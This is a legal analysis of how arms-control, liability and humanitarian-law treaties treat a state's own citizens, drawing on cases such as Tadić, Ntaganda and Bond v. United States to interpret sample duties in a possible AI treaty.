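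In the United Nations report's long summary of the debate on Article I, no delegation raises the case of a state attacking its own population. The exclusion of people at home therefore looks like a by-product of an argument about reciprocity, and nobody defended that exclusion on its merits. In an American statement on the finished text, held by the Ford Library, the delegation described causing the catastrophes on the agreed list, which includes earthquakes and tsunamis, as "absolutely prohibited", even though it had just limited the ban to damage "to another party".

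The Netherlands lost the argument about non-parties but still declared that it accepts the duty in Article I toward states outside the convention too, if they follow that article themselves. Vöneky attributes the same declaration to the United Kingdom. Kuwait, by contrast, limited its duty to parties that keep to the ban. The Dutch declaration protects more foreign states, but it does not protect Dutch citizens from their own government.

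Later meetings did not change the phrase, although they had the chance. Under Article VIII, in the treaty text on UN Documents, a review conference must examine how effective Article I is in eliminating the dangers of hostile use. At the first conference, in 1984, a few states tried and failed to have Article I recognised as a duty owed to the international community as a whole. According to an account of that conference on vLex, a legal database, the parties expressed satisfaction that nobody had needed the complaints procedure.

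In 1992 the second conference agreed that hostile use of herbicides could fall under the ban only if it met the criteria of Article I, including damage to another party. A draft General Assembly resolution that autumn welcomed the conference's finding that the parties had faithfully kept Article I (United Nations, 1992). In 2013 the UN asked the parties whether they wanted a third conference. Fewer than ten said yes, so it never took place.

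### Rockets: the company is covered, its neighbours are not

The Space Liability Convention of 1972, which covers accidents, excludes a state's own nationals more deliberately. Under Article II, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage that its space object causes on the surface of the Earth or to aircraft in flight, so the claimant need not prove that anyone was careless. A launching state is one that launches the object, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. Article VII(a) excludes damage to "nationals of that launching State" from the convention.

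The negotiators excluded the launching state's own citizens because that state's law could compensate them. This is reasonable up to a point, since without the convention a foreign victim would depend on the courts and legislature of a country where he has no vote, while a citizen can at least press her own government for a remedy. But the convention does not oblige any state to provide a remedy, so it does not help a citizen whose parliament has never passed a suitable law.

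Suppose that an American company launches a rocket from Florida and debris falls on a nearby town, injuring an American shopkeeper and a Canadian tourist in the same street. Canada can claim compensation from the United States for the tourist without proving fault, and he does not have to go through the American courts first. The shopkeeper has whatever American law gives her. She can sue the company, but she may have to prove negligence, and the treaty is no use to her. The result changes with nationality more than with place:

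| Person injured by the American rocket | Where | Does the convention apply? |
|---|---|---|
| American shopkeeper | Florida | No, under Article VII(a) |
| Canadian tourist | Florida | Yes |
| Canadian engineer whom the US government invited close to the launch site | Florida | No, under Article VII(b) |
| Canadian farmer | Canada | Yes |
| American tourist | Canada | No, under Article VII(a) |

Space debris has caused damage both abroad and in the country it came from. When the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union eventually paid three million. In March 2024, a piece of NASA hardware jettisoned from the International Space Station went through the roof of a family's house in Naples, Florida. The family had to claim against NASA under American law.

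The United States could not escape Canada's claim because a private company owned the rocket. Launching from American territory was enough to make the United States a launching state. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 goes further by making states internationally responsible for "national activities in outer space", including those of "non-governmental entities". It also requires private operators to have "authorization and continuing supervision" from the appropriate state. This responsibility for private activities is a large exception to the ordinary rules of attribution.

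Article VII of the same treaty nevertheless makes a launching state liable only for damage to "another State Party" or its people, so the shopkeeper again has no claim to compensation under the treaty. She still benefits from the supervision in practice, since an inspector who grounds an unsafe rocket protects everyone in town. An AI treaty that copied this design could make the United States responsible for everything OpenAI's agents do, but American victims would still have no claim under it.

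### Nuclear accidents: equal claims, and a reserve for damage abroad

By contrast, nuclear accident treaties from the same period also cover a state's own people. The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage of 1963 make the operator of a nuclear plant liable even if it was not at fault. Victims claim in a national court, normally in the country where the accident happened. Both conventions forbid discrimination by nationality, domicile or residence, so someone who lives beside a French reactor has the same kind of claim as someone across the border in Germany.

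The way victims claim probably explains much of the difference. Under the space convention one government pays another, and a government cannot sensibly bring an international claim against itself. Under the nuclear conventions an injured person sues the operator, so nobody needs a foreign government to act for them. The negotiators would have had to add a rule to keep the locals out, and they added one to keep them in. (Preventing such accidents is the business of a separate treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety.)

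The Convention on Supplementary Compensation of 1997 adds an international fund for accidents that exhaust the first layer of compensation, and this fund gives some preference to victims abroad. Half of it pays for damage both inside and outside the state where the reactor stands. The other half pays only for damage outside that state that the first half has left uncompensated. If the fund had 100 million dollars to distribute, people at home could draw on at most 50 million, in competition with claimants abroad. Eligibility for the second half depends on where the damage happens, so after an accident in the United States it could help an American living in Canada. The second half is not reserved in this way if the state with the reactor has provided a large enough first layer itself.

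### Smoke across a border

Customary law also requires states to prevent harm to other states. The classic source of this duty is the *Trail Smelter* arbitration between the United States and Canada, decided in awards of 1938 and 1941. Fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, had damaged farms and forests in Washington State. The tribunal held that no state has the right to "use or permit the use of its territory" in a way that causes serious injury by fumes to another state's territory, or to people and property there. Because the rule covers what a state permits as well as what it does itself, Canada was responsible even though a private company owned and ran the smelter. Neither the case nor the rule covered damage within Canada.

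In 2001 the International Law Commission completed draft articles on preventing transboundary harm from hazardous activities, separate from its articles on state responsibility. Under these draft articles, the state where the activity takes place must take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm or reduce the risk of it. It must require prior authorisation, have someone assess the risk, and notify the states likely to be affected. One article helps people at home, because it requires states to inform the public likely to be affected about the risk and does not limit this duty to the public abroad. But the Commission defined transboundary harm as harm in places under another state's jurisdiction or control, so the articles do not cover an activity that endangers only the home population.

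The draft articles also cover only risks of harm through "physical consequences". It is doubtful that an agent reading files on an Australian server has such consequences. Under these articles, Australia would have an uncertain claim over the Medicare portal, and Americans would have no claim over the Census Bureau.

### Whether silence means inclusion

A lawyer who favours the wide reading of clause B, the sample duty to "protect persons from dangerous AI systems", can argue that states used express words in these treaties when they wanted to leave out their own people. Examples are "to any other State Party" and "nationals of that launching State". Clause B has no such words, so on this argument a court should not add them.

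Article VII(a) of the space convention, which excludes the launching state's own nationals, has a practical effect, even though an injured national may seem to have no foreign government to claim for her. The convention lets a state claim for anyone injured on its territory if the person's own state has not done so. Without Article VII(a), Canada could have claimed against the United States for the American tourist hurt in Canada. The drafters needed the clause to exclude her, which suggests that the general words about damage would otherwise have covered her.

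ENMOD supports the argument less well. Its wording excludes a state's own population, but nothing in the negotiating record suggests that anyone intended this. If drafters can exclude citizens without thinking about it, they can also omit limiting words by oversight, and a court could then infer little about the parties' intent from the absence of such words in an AI treaty.

The narrow side also has a counterargument, though it is weaker than it sounds. The nuclear conventions protect people at home through an express rule against discrimination, so perhaps drafters who want to include a state's own people say so expressly. But "nuclear damage" is a general term that already covers the reactor's neighbours, and the rule stops courts and legislatures from treating some victims worse than others. It would be odd to conclude that the neighbours would have no claim without the rule.

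A better argument for the narrow reading is that different people negotiated these treaties, decades apart and for different purposes. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties doesn't make one treaty's wording binding on the next. Article 31 does require an interpreter to consider other relevant rules of international law, including the customary duty on transboundary harm. If that duty concerns only other states, a court might read "protect persons" with the same limit. But the Commission had to write that limit into its definition of harm, and clause B has no such definition.

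The express exclusions therefore give modest support for including citizens in clause B, though a preamble devoted to cross-border risks could outweigh them. The same reasoning may also exclude companies from a clause that does not mention them, because the Outer Space Treaty expressly includes private operators. If a lawyer uses this reasoning to bring American citizens under clause B, a government that wants to exclude OpenAI is likely to use it too.

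## The law of war and autonomous weapons: protection that depends on nationality

The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, which protects civilians in wartime, also expressly excludes a state's own nationals. Criminal courts have narrowed this exclusion over time as they applied it to prisoners.

### Who counts as a protected person

Article 4, reproduced in ILSA's *Geneva Convention IV*, covers people who are in the hands of a party to a conflict, or of an occupying power, "of which they are not nationals". Zwanenburg (2025) explains in *Are "Unprivileged Belligerents" Protected by the Civilians Convention and, If So, How?* that most of the Convention's protections apply only to these "protected persons". On the prevailing view, people are in a state's hands if they are on its territory or on territory it occupies, even if they are not under arrest.

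A country at war might use an AI system to identify security risks and intern the people it flags. Two women in the same camp, one an enemy national and the other a citizen, would have different rights. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, the state may intern the enemy national only if its security makes this absolutely necessary, and she can have a court or board review the decision. The Convention gives the citizen neither safeguard, so she depends on domestic law and human rights law.

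The same Convention has broader wording elsewhere. Part II, which deals with matters such as hospitals and contact between separated families, covers "the whole of the populations of the countries in conflict". The other Geneva Conventions differ too:

| Rule | People it protects | Does it protect a state's own people? |
|---|---|---|
| First and Second Conventions | Wounded, sick and shipwrecked members of armed forces | Yes |
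| Third Convention | Prisoners of war in the enemy's power | No |
| Fourth Convention, Part II | The whole population | Yes |
| Fourth Convention, most other protections | Civilians in the hands of a state that is not their own | No |
| Common Article 3 | People taking no active part in a civil war | Yes |

Article 4 begins with the general word "persons" and needs further words to exclude nationals. This supports the wide reading of clause B, the sample duty to protect "persons", as does the exclusion in the Space Liability Convention.

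### Civil wars

All four Conventions contain the same Article 3, which lawyers call common Article 3. It applies to armed conflicts that are not between states. Each side must treat humanely everyone who takes no active part in the fighting, including fighters who have surrendered or are out of action because of wounds, sickness or detention. The article bans murder, torture, hostage-taking and sentencing people without a proper trial.

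Common Article 3 of the Geneva Conventions has no nationality test. In a civil war both sides usually have the same nationality, so the test in Article 4 of the Fourth Convention would have excluded almost everyone who needed protection. A government that captures a rebel who is also its citizen must therefore treat him humanely under a treaty it made with other states.

This is good evidence that general words can cover a state's own people in a domestic setting. A lawyer arguing for a narrow reading could answer that states accepted only a short list of minimum rules for civil wars and reserved the detailed protections for foreigners. Common Article 3 also requires an armed conflict, so it does not apply to a riot or to ordinary policing.

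### Tadić: from nationality to allegiance

The wars in Yugoslavia in the 1990s did not fit Article 4 well. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, took part in crimes against non-Serb civilians in the Prijedor area of Bosnia in 1992. He was tried by the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which the UN Security Council had set up. The trial judges acquitted him of "grave breaches" of the Geneva Conventions, the most serious category of violations, because they did not consider his victims, who were arguably Bosnian nationals like him, to be protected persons.

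In ICTY (1999), the appeal judges reversed that part of the verdict. They found first that the Yugoslav state in Belgrade had overall control of the Bosnian Serb army, so the army acted as an organ of that state. The victims were therefore in the hands of a foreign state, and Article 4 applied even when read literally.

The judges also held that Article 4 would apply even if everyone involved still had the nationality of the old Yugoslavia in mid-1992, because the crucial test was allegiance to a party to the conflict rather than formal citizenship. The victims owed no allegiance to Belgrade and received no diplomatic protection from it.

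The judges gave three reasons for this. First, the drafters in 1949 meant to protect some refugees from their own state, such as German Jews who had fled to France before 1940 and then came under German occupation. Second, Article 4 excludes citizens of neutral and allied countries only while their country has normal diplomatic representation with the state holding them, which suggests that the drafters cared whether anyone could speak up for a prisoner. Third, new states appear during modern ethnic wars, so a person's passport may be a poor guide to which side will protect him. In the judges' view, Article 4 was meant to protect civilians "to the maximum extent possible".

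The obvious objection is that the judges rewrote the text. Article 4 uses the word "nationals", and an interpreter should start from its ordinary legal meaning. The drafters dealt with refugees in specific provisions, which suggests that they expected nationality to decide the other cases. The objection is stronger in a criminal trial, where a defendant should be able to tell from the law what it forbids. The point did not affect the result in *Tadić*, because the finding about Belgrade's control was enough.

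It did make a difference in the *Čelebići* case, where Bosnian government forces held Bosnian Serbs, nationals of their own state, in a camp. The appeal judges nevertheless saw no good reason in 2001 to depart from *Tadić*, according to an extract in *Protected persons*, from the case-law database of the IRMCT, the tribunal's successor. In the *Aleksovski* appeal of 2000, which Case Matrix Network reproduces, the judges had also accepted that prisoners could have protected status even if they shared their captors' nationality. A later judgment, extracted in the IRMCT's *Nationality of victims*, concerned Muslim members of the Bosnian Croat army whom that army had detained. The judges treated them as protected from 30 June 1993 because the army by then perceived them as loyal to the other side.

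These rulings help citizens whom a government treats as enemies, but not citizens it still regards as loyal. In the internment example, the citizen would have a good claim to protected status if the AI system flagged her because she belonged to the enemy's ethnic group, but probably not if it flagged her because of a data error and nobody doubted her loyalty. Allegiance is a better test than nationality for ethnic wars, but it still excludes most of a state's own population.

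For clause B, the judges' method matters more than the test they chose. They let a humanitarian purpose override a word that supported the opposite reading. A court that wanted to include nationals in clause B would have an easier task, because no word in the clause excludes them.

*Tadić* is much less helpful on private developers, because its looser test of overall control applied only to organised armed groups. For everyone else, the judges kept a test close to the ordinary rules of attribution.

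### Ntaganda: crimes against one's own side

The second case concerned whether the law of war protects members of an armed group from their own comrades. Bosco Ntaganda was a commander in a rebel group in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court (ICC) charged him over the rape and sexual slavery of child soldiers in that group. His lawyers argued that crimes within an armed force were outside the law of war and so could not be war crimes.

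The appeal judges unanimously rejected this in the ICC's *Judgment on the appeal of Mr Ntaganda* (2017). They began with the wording of the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty. For some war crimes, it requires the victim to be a protected person or to be taking no active part in the fighting. The provisions on rape and sexual slavery do not require this, and the judges saw no sign that the drafters had meant them to.

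The judges then checked whether the wider law of war limited protection to people on the other side. The rules on prisoners and on civilians in enemy hands have this limit, but the judges attributed it to the subject matter of those two Conventions. The First and Second Conventions also protect a state's own wounded, as did the original Geneva Convention of 1864, which said wounded soldiers should receive care "to whatever nation they may belong". Common Article 3 applies whichever side the victim was on. The judges found no general rule that excluded people from protection against their own side.

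To keep ordinary crimes out of the law of war, the judges relied instead on the requirement that the conduct take place in the context of an armed conflict and be associated with it. They acknowledged that their conclusion seemed unprecedented. The court convicted Ntaganda on these two counts and others in 2019.

Critics replied that the law of war governs how enemies treat each other. Longobardo (2019), in *The Criminalisation of Intra-Party Offences in Light of Some Recent ICC Decisions*, sets out this traditional view, which leaves abuse within one side to domestic law and human rights law. He thinks that such abuse can be a war crime only if the law of war, correctly interpreted, supports that result, and that the Rome Statute alone is not enough. *Contorting Common Article 3*, a critique of the Red Cross commentary, objects that no state practice supports extending common Article 3 to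 offences within one force. The ICC judges knew of no case in which a court had applied the grave breaches rules this way.

The law professor Kevin Jon Heller made a narrower and stronger objection in Opinio Juris' *ICC Appeals Chamber Says A War Crime Does Not Have to Violate IHL* (2017). (IHL, or international humanitarian law, is another name for the law of war.) Heller agreed that a soldier can commit a war crime against a wounded or captive comrade, but he objected that the judges had also covered active fighters, whom none of the Geneva Conventions protects from their own side. He argued that a treaty that lists the people it protects leaves out everyone else, even if the drafters don't say so. In his view, the prosecution therefore had to find a rule that Ntaganda had broken, and Ntaganda did not have to find an exception.

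Heller thought the judges could have reached the same result on a safer legal basis, by treating the children as out of the fighting while their abusers held them. Prosperi (2017), in *The ICC Appeals Chamber Was Not Wrong*, defended the outcome but also thought the judges could have reasoned better. Heller's approach seems the most convincing, because it protects the children without claiming that the law of war covers everything one soldier does to another.

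A dispute over clause B would raise the same two arguments. The ICC judges included everyone because they found no rule of exclusion, whereas Heller wanted a rule of inclusion first. But Heller's position depends on a list of protected people, and clause B has none. The case is also only an indirect precedent for what a state owes its citizens, because it decided one man's criminal guilt and dealt with membership of an armed group rather than nationality.

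### Why rules for war leave out the police

Governments are now negotiating over AI within this body of law. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes autonomous weapons as ones that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". That description isn't specific to war. It would also cover a gun on a border fence that picks its own targets, or a police drone that fires rubber bullets at people it classifies as rioters.

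The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The CCW originally applied only to wars between states and some wars against colonial rule. A 2001 amendment extended it to civil wars for the states that accept the amendment, but expressly excluded riots and isolated acts of violence.

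The nationality of the victims makes no difference to these limits. If an army sends an autonomous drone against rebels in a civil war, a protocol with the amended scope would apply even though the rebels are citizens. If police send the same drone against a demonstration in peacetime, the protocol would not apply to anyone in the crowd. At the border, the unprotected people would mostly be foreigners. But police deal mainly with their own country's population, so a protocol limited to war would not cover most situations in which a government might use such a weapon on its own people.

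Governments can also abuse the distinction between the two situations by denying that unrest at home has become an armed conflict, as they often do. Even during a war, the protocol would not cover police work unrelated to the conflict.

Human Rights Watch and other members of the Stop Killer Robots campaign want new law to cover police and border use as well. In 2023 more than thirty Latin American and Caribbean governments, meeting in Costa Rica, called for a treaty that would secure compliance with both human rights law and the law of war. Human rights law governs policing in peacetime, so such a treaty would be hard to limit to war. The campaign has put war first in its recent lobbying, though. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) opens with autonomous weapons in Ukraine and military AI in Iran and Gaza.

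The case for a narrower text rests largely on the forum. According to a UN transcript, the chair of the preparatory expert group reminded delegates that the group had to work "in the context of the objectives and purpose of the Convention". The CCW is a law-of-war treaty, so governments can argue that policing belongs in human rights bodies. This procedural point is fair but not conclusive, because the 2001 amendment allows later protocols to set their own scope.

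There is a better argument on substance. Soldiers may generally kill enemy fighters on sight, while police may use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life. If negotiators took rules that permit some autonomous weapons in war and applied them to the police as well, they might make such weapons look acceptable in places where human rights law would forbid them. Separate, stricter rules for policing would avoid that problem. Leaving the police out altogether would not, and it could produce a strange result. The ICRC wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly. Under a protocol limited to war, a government could not use such a weapon on an enemy soldier but would break no rule of the protocol by using it on a citizen at a protest. (The chemical weapons ban has an exception for law enforcement too, though its general prohibition is not limited to war.)

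### The Review Conference of November 2026

Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* describes the expert group's task as agreeing on "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty. Around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and a single objection can block a decision under the CCW's consensus rule.

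The compromise came early on 21 November, after talks through the night. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), an expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate one.

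The press accounts describe a dispute over whether the rules should be binding, not whether they should cover the police. The Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference expects the coming work to help determine which weapons states should ban under the law of war and which they may use under regulation, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). If the experts keep to this law-of-war framing, the rules will not cover police use unless someone explicitly adds it.

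The outcome also matters for private companies that build these weapons. The ICRC has asked for limits on both developing and using autonomous weapons. A rule about use would mainly bind armies, but a rule about development could also affect domestic developers. As with clause A, it would probably do so only if it also required each party to control what companies build.

States that want a wider treaty could pursue one in the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote and is not tied to the CCW's scope. In October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution in one of its committees calling for negotiations on an instrument. A treaty written there could cover police and border use from the start, but the United States, Russia and Israel could decline to join, and their citizens would then gain nothing from its wider scope.

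## The chemical weapons ban: "never under any circumstances", at home as well

The first general treaty on chemical weapons covered their use in war, and it was doubtful whether it protected people from their own government. A protocol on autonomous weapons that applied only in war would have the same gap. For chemical weapons, states closed most of the gap in 1993 with a new convention, whose ban is not limited to use against an enemy and which also requires each party to control private persons.

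### A promise between enemies

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 was a response to the gas attacks of the First World War. Its parties accept a ban on the "use in war" of poisonous gases, extend it to bacteriological warfare and "agree to be bound as between themselves" (ICRC, *Protocol for the Prohibition of the Use of Asphyxiating, Poisonous or Other*, 1925). They could still make and store gas. Many reserved the right to retaliate in kind, and NTI's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* describes it as in effect a ban on first use.

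In March 1988, late in the Iran–Iraq War, Iranian troops and Kurdish fighters took Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq near the Iranian border. Iraqi forces then attacked it with chemical weapons. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Iraq once devastated Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by* (2024) describes an attack on the Kurdish civilian population. The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War* gives an Iranian figure of more than 5,500 dead and a Kurdish researcher's count of at least 3,200 residents killed. Most of the dead were Iraqi citizens.

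Iraq and Iran were both parties to the Protocol. The better view is that it protected Iraq's own citizens at Halabja, because Halabja was a battlefield in a war between two parties and the words "use in war" are not limited by the victims' nationality. On this view, "as between themselves" identifies the states that owe each other the duty and leaves open whom the duty protects. A lawyer for Iraq could have argued instead that Iraq had promised other states not to gas them, and that this promise did not cover its own citizens.

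That answer does not work for the Kurdish villages that Iraq gassed in late August 1988, after the ceasefire with Iran. By then Iraq was fighting only its own rebels, who could not be parties to the Protocol. On 26 August the UN Security Council, in a resolution reproduced by the ICRC, condemned the use of chemical weapons "in the conflict between Iran and Iraq" as a violation of the Protocol. That wording did not cover the attacks on the villages.

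The US State Department acknowledged that autumn that "questions have been raised" about whether the Protocol covered internal conflicts, but maintained that customary law forbade gassing civilians in them. The appeal judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal quoted this statement in 1995, in an early ruling in the *Tadić* case. They found a general consensus against chemical weapons in civil wars and called it "preposterous" that a state might use on its own rebels a weapon it could not use on a foreign army. The ruling is persuasive on the law as it stood in 1995, but it is less certain that the rule already bound Iraq in 1988, because much of the judges' evidence was the outcry over Iraq's gas attacks that year.

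Few people stood trial for the Halabja attack. Prosecutors in Iraq charged Saddam Hussein over it, but he was never tried on that charge, according to a decision on the legal database Lexploria. Dutch courts convicted a businessman, Frans van Anraat, of complicity in war crimes for supplying Iraq with an ingredient of mustard gas.

### A ban that names no victim

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had already dropped the language of reciprocity. Its Article I commits each party "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain biological weapons. The article does not mention use, but using a weapon generally requires possessing it, and in 1996 the parties confirmed that the convention effectively bans use.

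The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997. In Article I, each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. A party therefore cannot claim an exception for civil war, peacetime or retaliation.

The words "to use chemical weapons" cover use against anyone, including a state's own people, because nothing in the article limits who the victims are. ENMOD, by contrast, requires harm "to any other State Party". The phrase "never under any circumstances" makes it harder to read a limit into the article, but the ban would protect a state's own people without it. Clause A, the sample duty not to "develop or deploy dangerous AI systems", lacks the phrase but also sets no limit on victims, so it would protect them too.

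Article I binds only states. Article VII, reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires each party to prohibit "natural and legal persons" anywhere on its territory, or elsewhere under its jurisdiction, from doing anything the convention forbids to a state. Each party must enact penal legislation to enforce this prohibition and extend that legislation to its own citizens wherever they are. It must also not permit prohibited activities in any place under its control. In a paper on this legislation, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the treaty's implementing body, accepted that the sanctions may be criminal or administrative.

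Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention is less specific. It requires each party to "prohibit and prevent" the banned activities within its territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere. It does not mention criminal law, and it does not require a party to punish a citizen who carries out those activities in another country. But a party must do more than pass a law to "prevent" them. A party that outlawed germ weapons but let anyone order dangerous pathogens by post would have trouble showing that it had met this duty.

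Both treaties support the literal reading of clause A, under which the clause does not cover OpenAI. The main ban in each convention uses the word "develop", yet the drafters added a separate article for private persons. They would have had much less need for that article if "Each State Party undertakes never to develop" had already included companies.

### What police may use

The remaining dispute about a state's own population concerns policing. The convention defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes. Such a chemical counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and held in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Chlorine is therefore lawful at a waterworks but a chemical weapon in a barrel bomb. Under Article II(9)(d), one permitted purpose is "law enforcement including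 domestic riot control purposes".

Police may therefore use tear gas on a crowd of citizens, but Article I(5) forbids soldiers to use it as a method of warfare. This is partly because troops under attack cannot tell which gas it is and may retaliate with a deadlier one.

On the narrow reading of the exception, police may use only riot control agents, which the convention defines as unscheduled chemicals whose irritating or disabling effects soon disappear. Supporters of this reading say the convention uses the wider term "law enforcement" because some states wanted to keep executing prisoners by lethal injection. They also argue that a wider exception would undermine the convention's purpose, because a government could stockpile knockout gas for its army and call it police equipment. The US State Department had long suspected some countries of doing this, according to Lokmat Times' *Nations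 vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*.

On the broad reading, police may also use stronger chemicals if the type and quantity suit the task. This is probably the better reading of the words, because "including" makes riot control one example of law enforcement, and the drafters could easily have limited the exception to the riot control agents they had defined two paragraphs earlier. The test of type and quantity still restricts what police may use, and the convention's annex on verification rules out police use of nerve agents such as sarin altogether.

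In October 2002, gunmen held an audience hostage in Moscow's Dubrovka theatre. To end the siege, Russian special forces pumped in an aerosol of chemicals that act on the central nervous system, as anaesthetics and opioids do. The gas killed 125 people according to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*, or 129 hostages according to the State Department. Most of the hostages were Russian. Russia used a chemical weapon under the narrow reading, while under the broad reading a court would have to decide whether a gas that killed so many hostages was a suitable type for a rescue.

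On 1 December 2021, the parties decided that aerosolised use of central nervous system-acting chemicals "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes" (OPCW, *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals*, 2021). They relied on the OPCW's scientific advisers, who had found that an aerosol of these chemicals can have a very low safety margin because it spreads unevenly, people react to it differently and police need it to work fast.

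According to OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021), 85 states voted in favour and 33, including India, Pakistan and South Africa, abstained. The ten states that voted against were Belarus, Bolivia, Cambodia, China, Iran, Laos, Nicaragua, Russia, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe. Syria joined a statement by China, Iran and Russia on the subject but did not vote, because the parties had suspended its voting rights that April.

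Law in Action's *Treating People Like Roaches*, a blog post, suggests that the ten opponents may not feel constrained. A 2014 International Court of Justice ruling on Japanese whaling gives them a legal basis, because the court refused to treat resolutions that Japan had not supported as a later agreement between the parties. The majority can reply that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets its conference decide any matter within the treaty's scope. The conference's decision is strong evidence of what most parties think the exception means, but a court might not treat it as conclusive against Russia.

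The decision is also narrower than the American claim that it effectively ended the exemption. It does not choose between the two readings, and it covers one way of delivering one class of drugs:

| A government uses on its own citizens | Does the convention allow it? |
|---|---|
| Tear gas, against rioters | Yes, in suitable types and quantities |
| Tear gas, as a method of warfare against rebels | No |
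| An aerosolised anaesthetic, in a hostage rescue | No, according to the 2021 decision |
| An injected sedative, during an arrest | Disputed, and the 2021 decision does not cover it |
| Sarin, for any police purpose | No |

None of this depends on the victims' nationality. Both sides accept that the convention applies to domestic policing, but they disagree about which chemicals the exception allows police to use.

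### Syria and the poisoning of a Russian citizen

On 21 August 2013 Syrian government forces attacked the Ghouta area outside Damascus with gas, including sarin, and killed more than a thousand civilians, according to *«المنظمة الدولية لحظر الأسلحة الكيماوية» تعيد حقوق التصويت إلى سوريا* in the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. It was a party to the Geneva Protocol, but whether the Protocol applied to civil wars had long been in doubt, so the case against Syria rested mainly on customary law. In September the Security Council condemned the attack as a violation of international law but did not base that finding on a particular treaty.

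Syria joined the convention that autumn under Western pressure, and Article I applied from then on. The government went on using gas. UN and OPCW investigations concluded that its forces had used sarin and chlorine barrel bombs, as i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* recounts. Syria and Russia denied that the forces had done so, but did not claim that a government may gas its own citizens.

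In April 2021 the parties voted 87 to 15 to suspend some of Syria's rights, including its vote. This was the first such sanction against any member, according to the Associated Press's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The states that voted for it did not have to show that any of their own nationals had been hurt. But the penalty was light for attacks that had killed and injured thousands of people, and i24NEWS calls it largely symbolic.

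Syria did not really comply until after rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in 2024. The new government opened undeclared sites that held dozens of leftover chemical bombs and rockets, and the OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's rights in July 2026. The decision was by consensus, according to Eyon's report for the Syrian state news agency, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (2026). OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

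Governments have also invoked the convention over the poisoning of one man in his own country, in peacetime. In August 2020 someone in Russia poisoned the opposition politician Alexei Navalny, a Russian citizen, with a novichok nerve agent. Forty-five countries sent Russia formal questions under Article IX of the convention. According to a US government report, Iran Watch's *Condition 10(C) Report*, Russia never answered them in substance. At the December 2021 conference, the United Kingdom spoke of "Russian state responsibility for the chemical weapons attack", as quoted in The Trench's *OPCW*. Russia has denied responsibility.

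### Bond v. United States: a poisoner in Pennsylvania

A party's courts may be less willing than its diplomats to apply the ban at home. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had fathered a child with her close friend Myrlinda Haynes. Bond stole an arsenic compound from her employer, bought another toxic chemical online and spread them on Haynes's car door, mailbox and doorknob at least 24 times. Haynes usually saw the powder and avoided it, suffering only a minor burn on her thumb. After local police did little, postal inspectors installed cameras and caught Bond. Federal prosecutors charged her with mail theft and with using a chemical weapon, under the statute Congress passed to carry out Article VII. She pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal, and the trial court sentenced her to six years in prison.

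The statute copies the convention's definition almost word for word. Bond's chemicals could cause death or permanent harm, and revenge is not a permitted purpose, so she would be guilty under a literal reading. In 2014 all nine Supreme Court justices voted to overturn her chemical weapons conviction, but they disagreed about why.

Chief Justice Roberts wrote for six of the justices. In the United States, the constituent states prosecute most ordinary crime, and the Court presumes that Congress does not mean to take over that work unless it clearly says so. Roberts found no such clear statement in the statute. Nobody would ordinarily call what Bond did chemical warfare, and on the government's reading, a parent who thought of poisoning the family goldfish with a few drops of vinegar would possess a chemical weapon. The Court therefore read the statute to leave local assaults like Bond's to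 Pennsylvania.

Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito thought the statute plainly covered Bond and was therefore unconstitutional as applied to her. Scalia, joined by Thomas, argued that Congress's power to help make treaties does not let it carry them out through laws it could not otherwise pass. He would have abandoned *Missouri v. Holland*, a 1920 precedent that held otherwise. Thomas argued that the power to make treaties covers dealings with other nations but not purely domestic affairs. Alito would have limited it to matters of legitimate international concern, and he did not think Bond's kind of crime was one.

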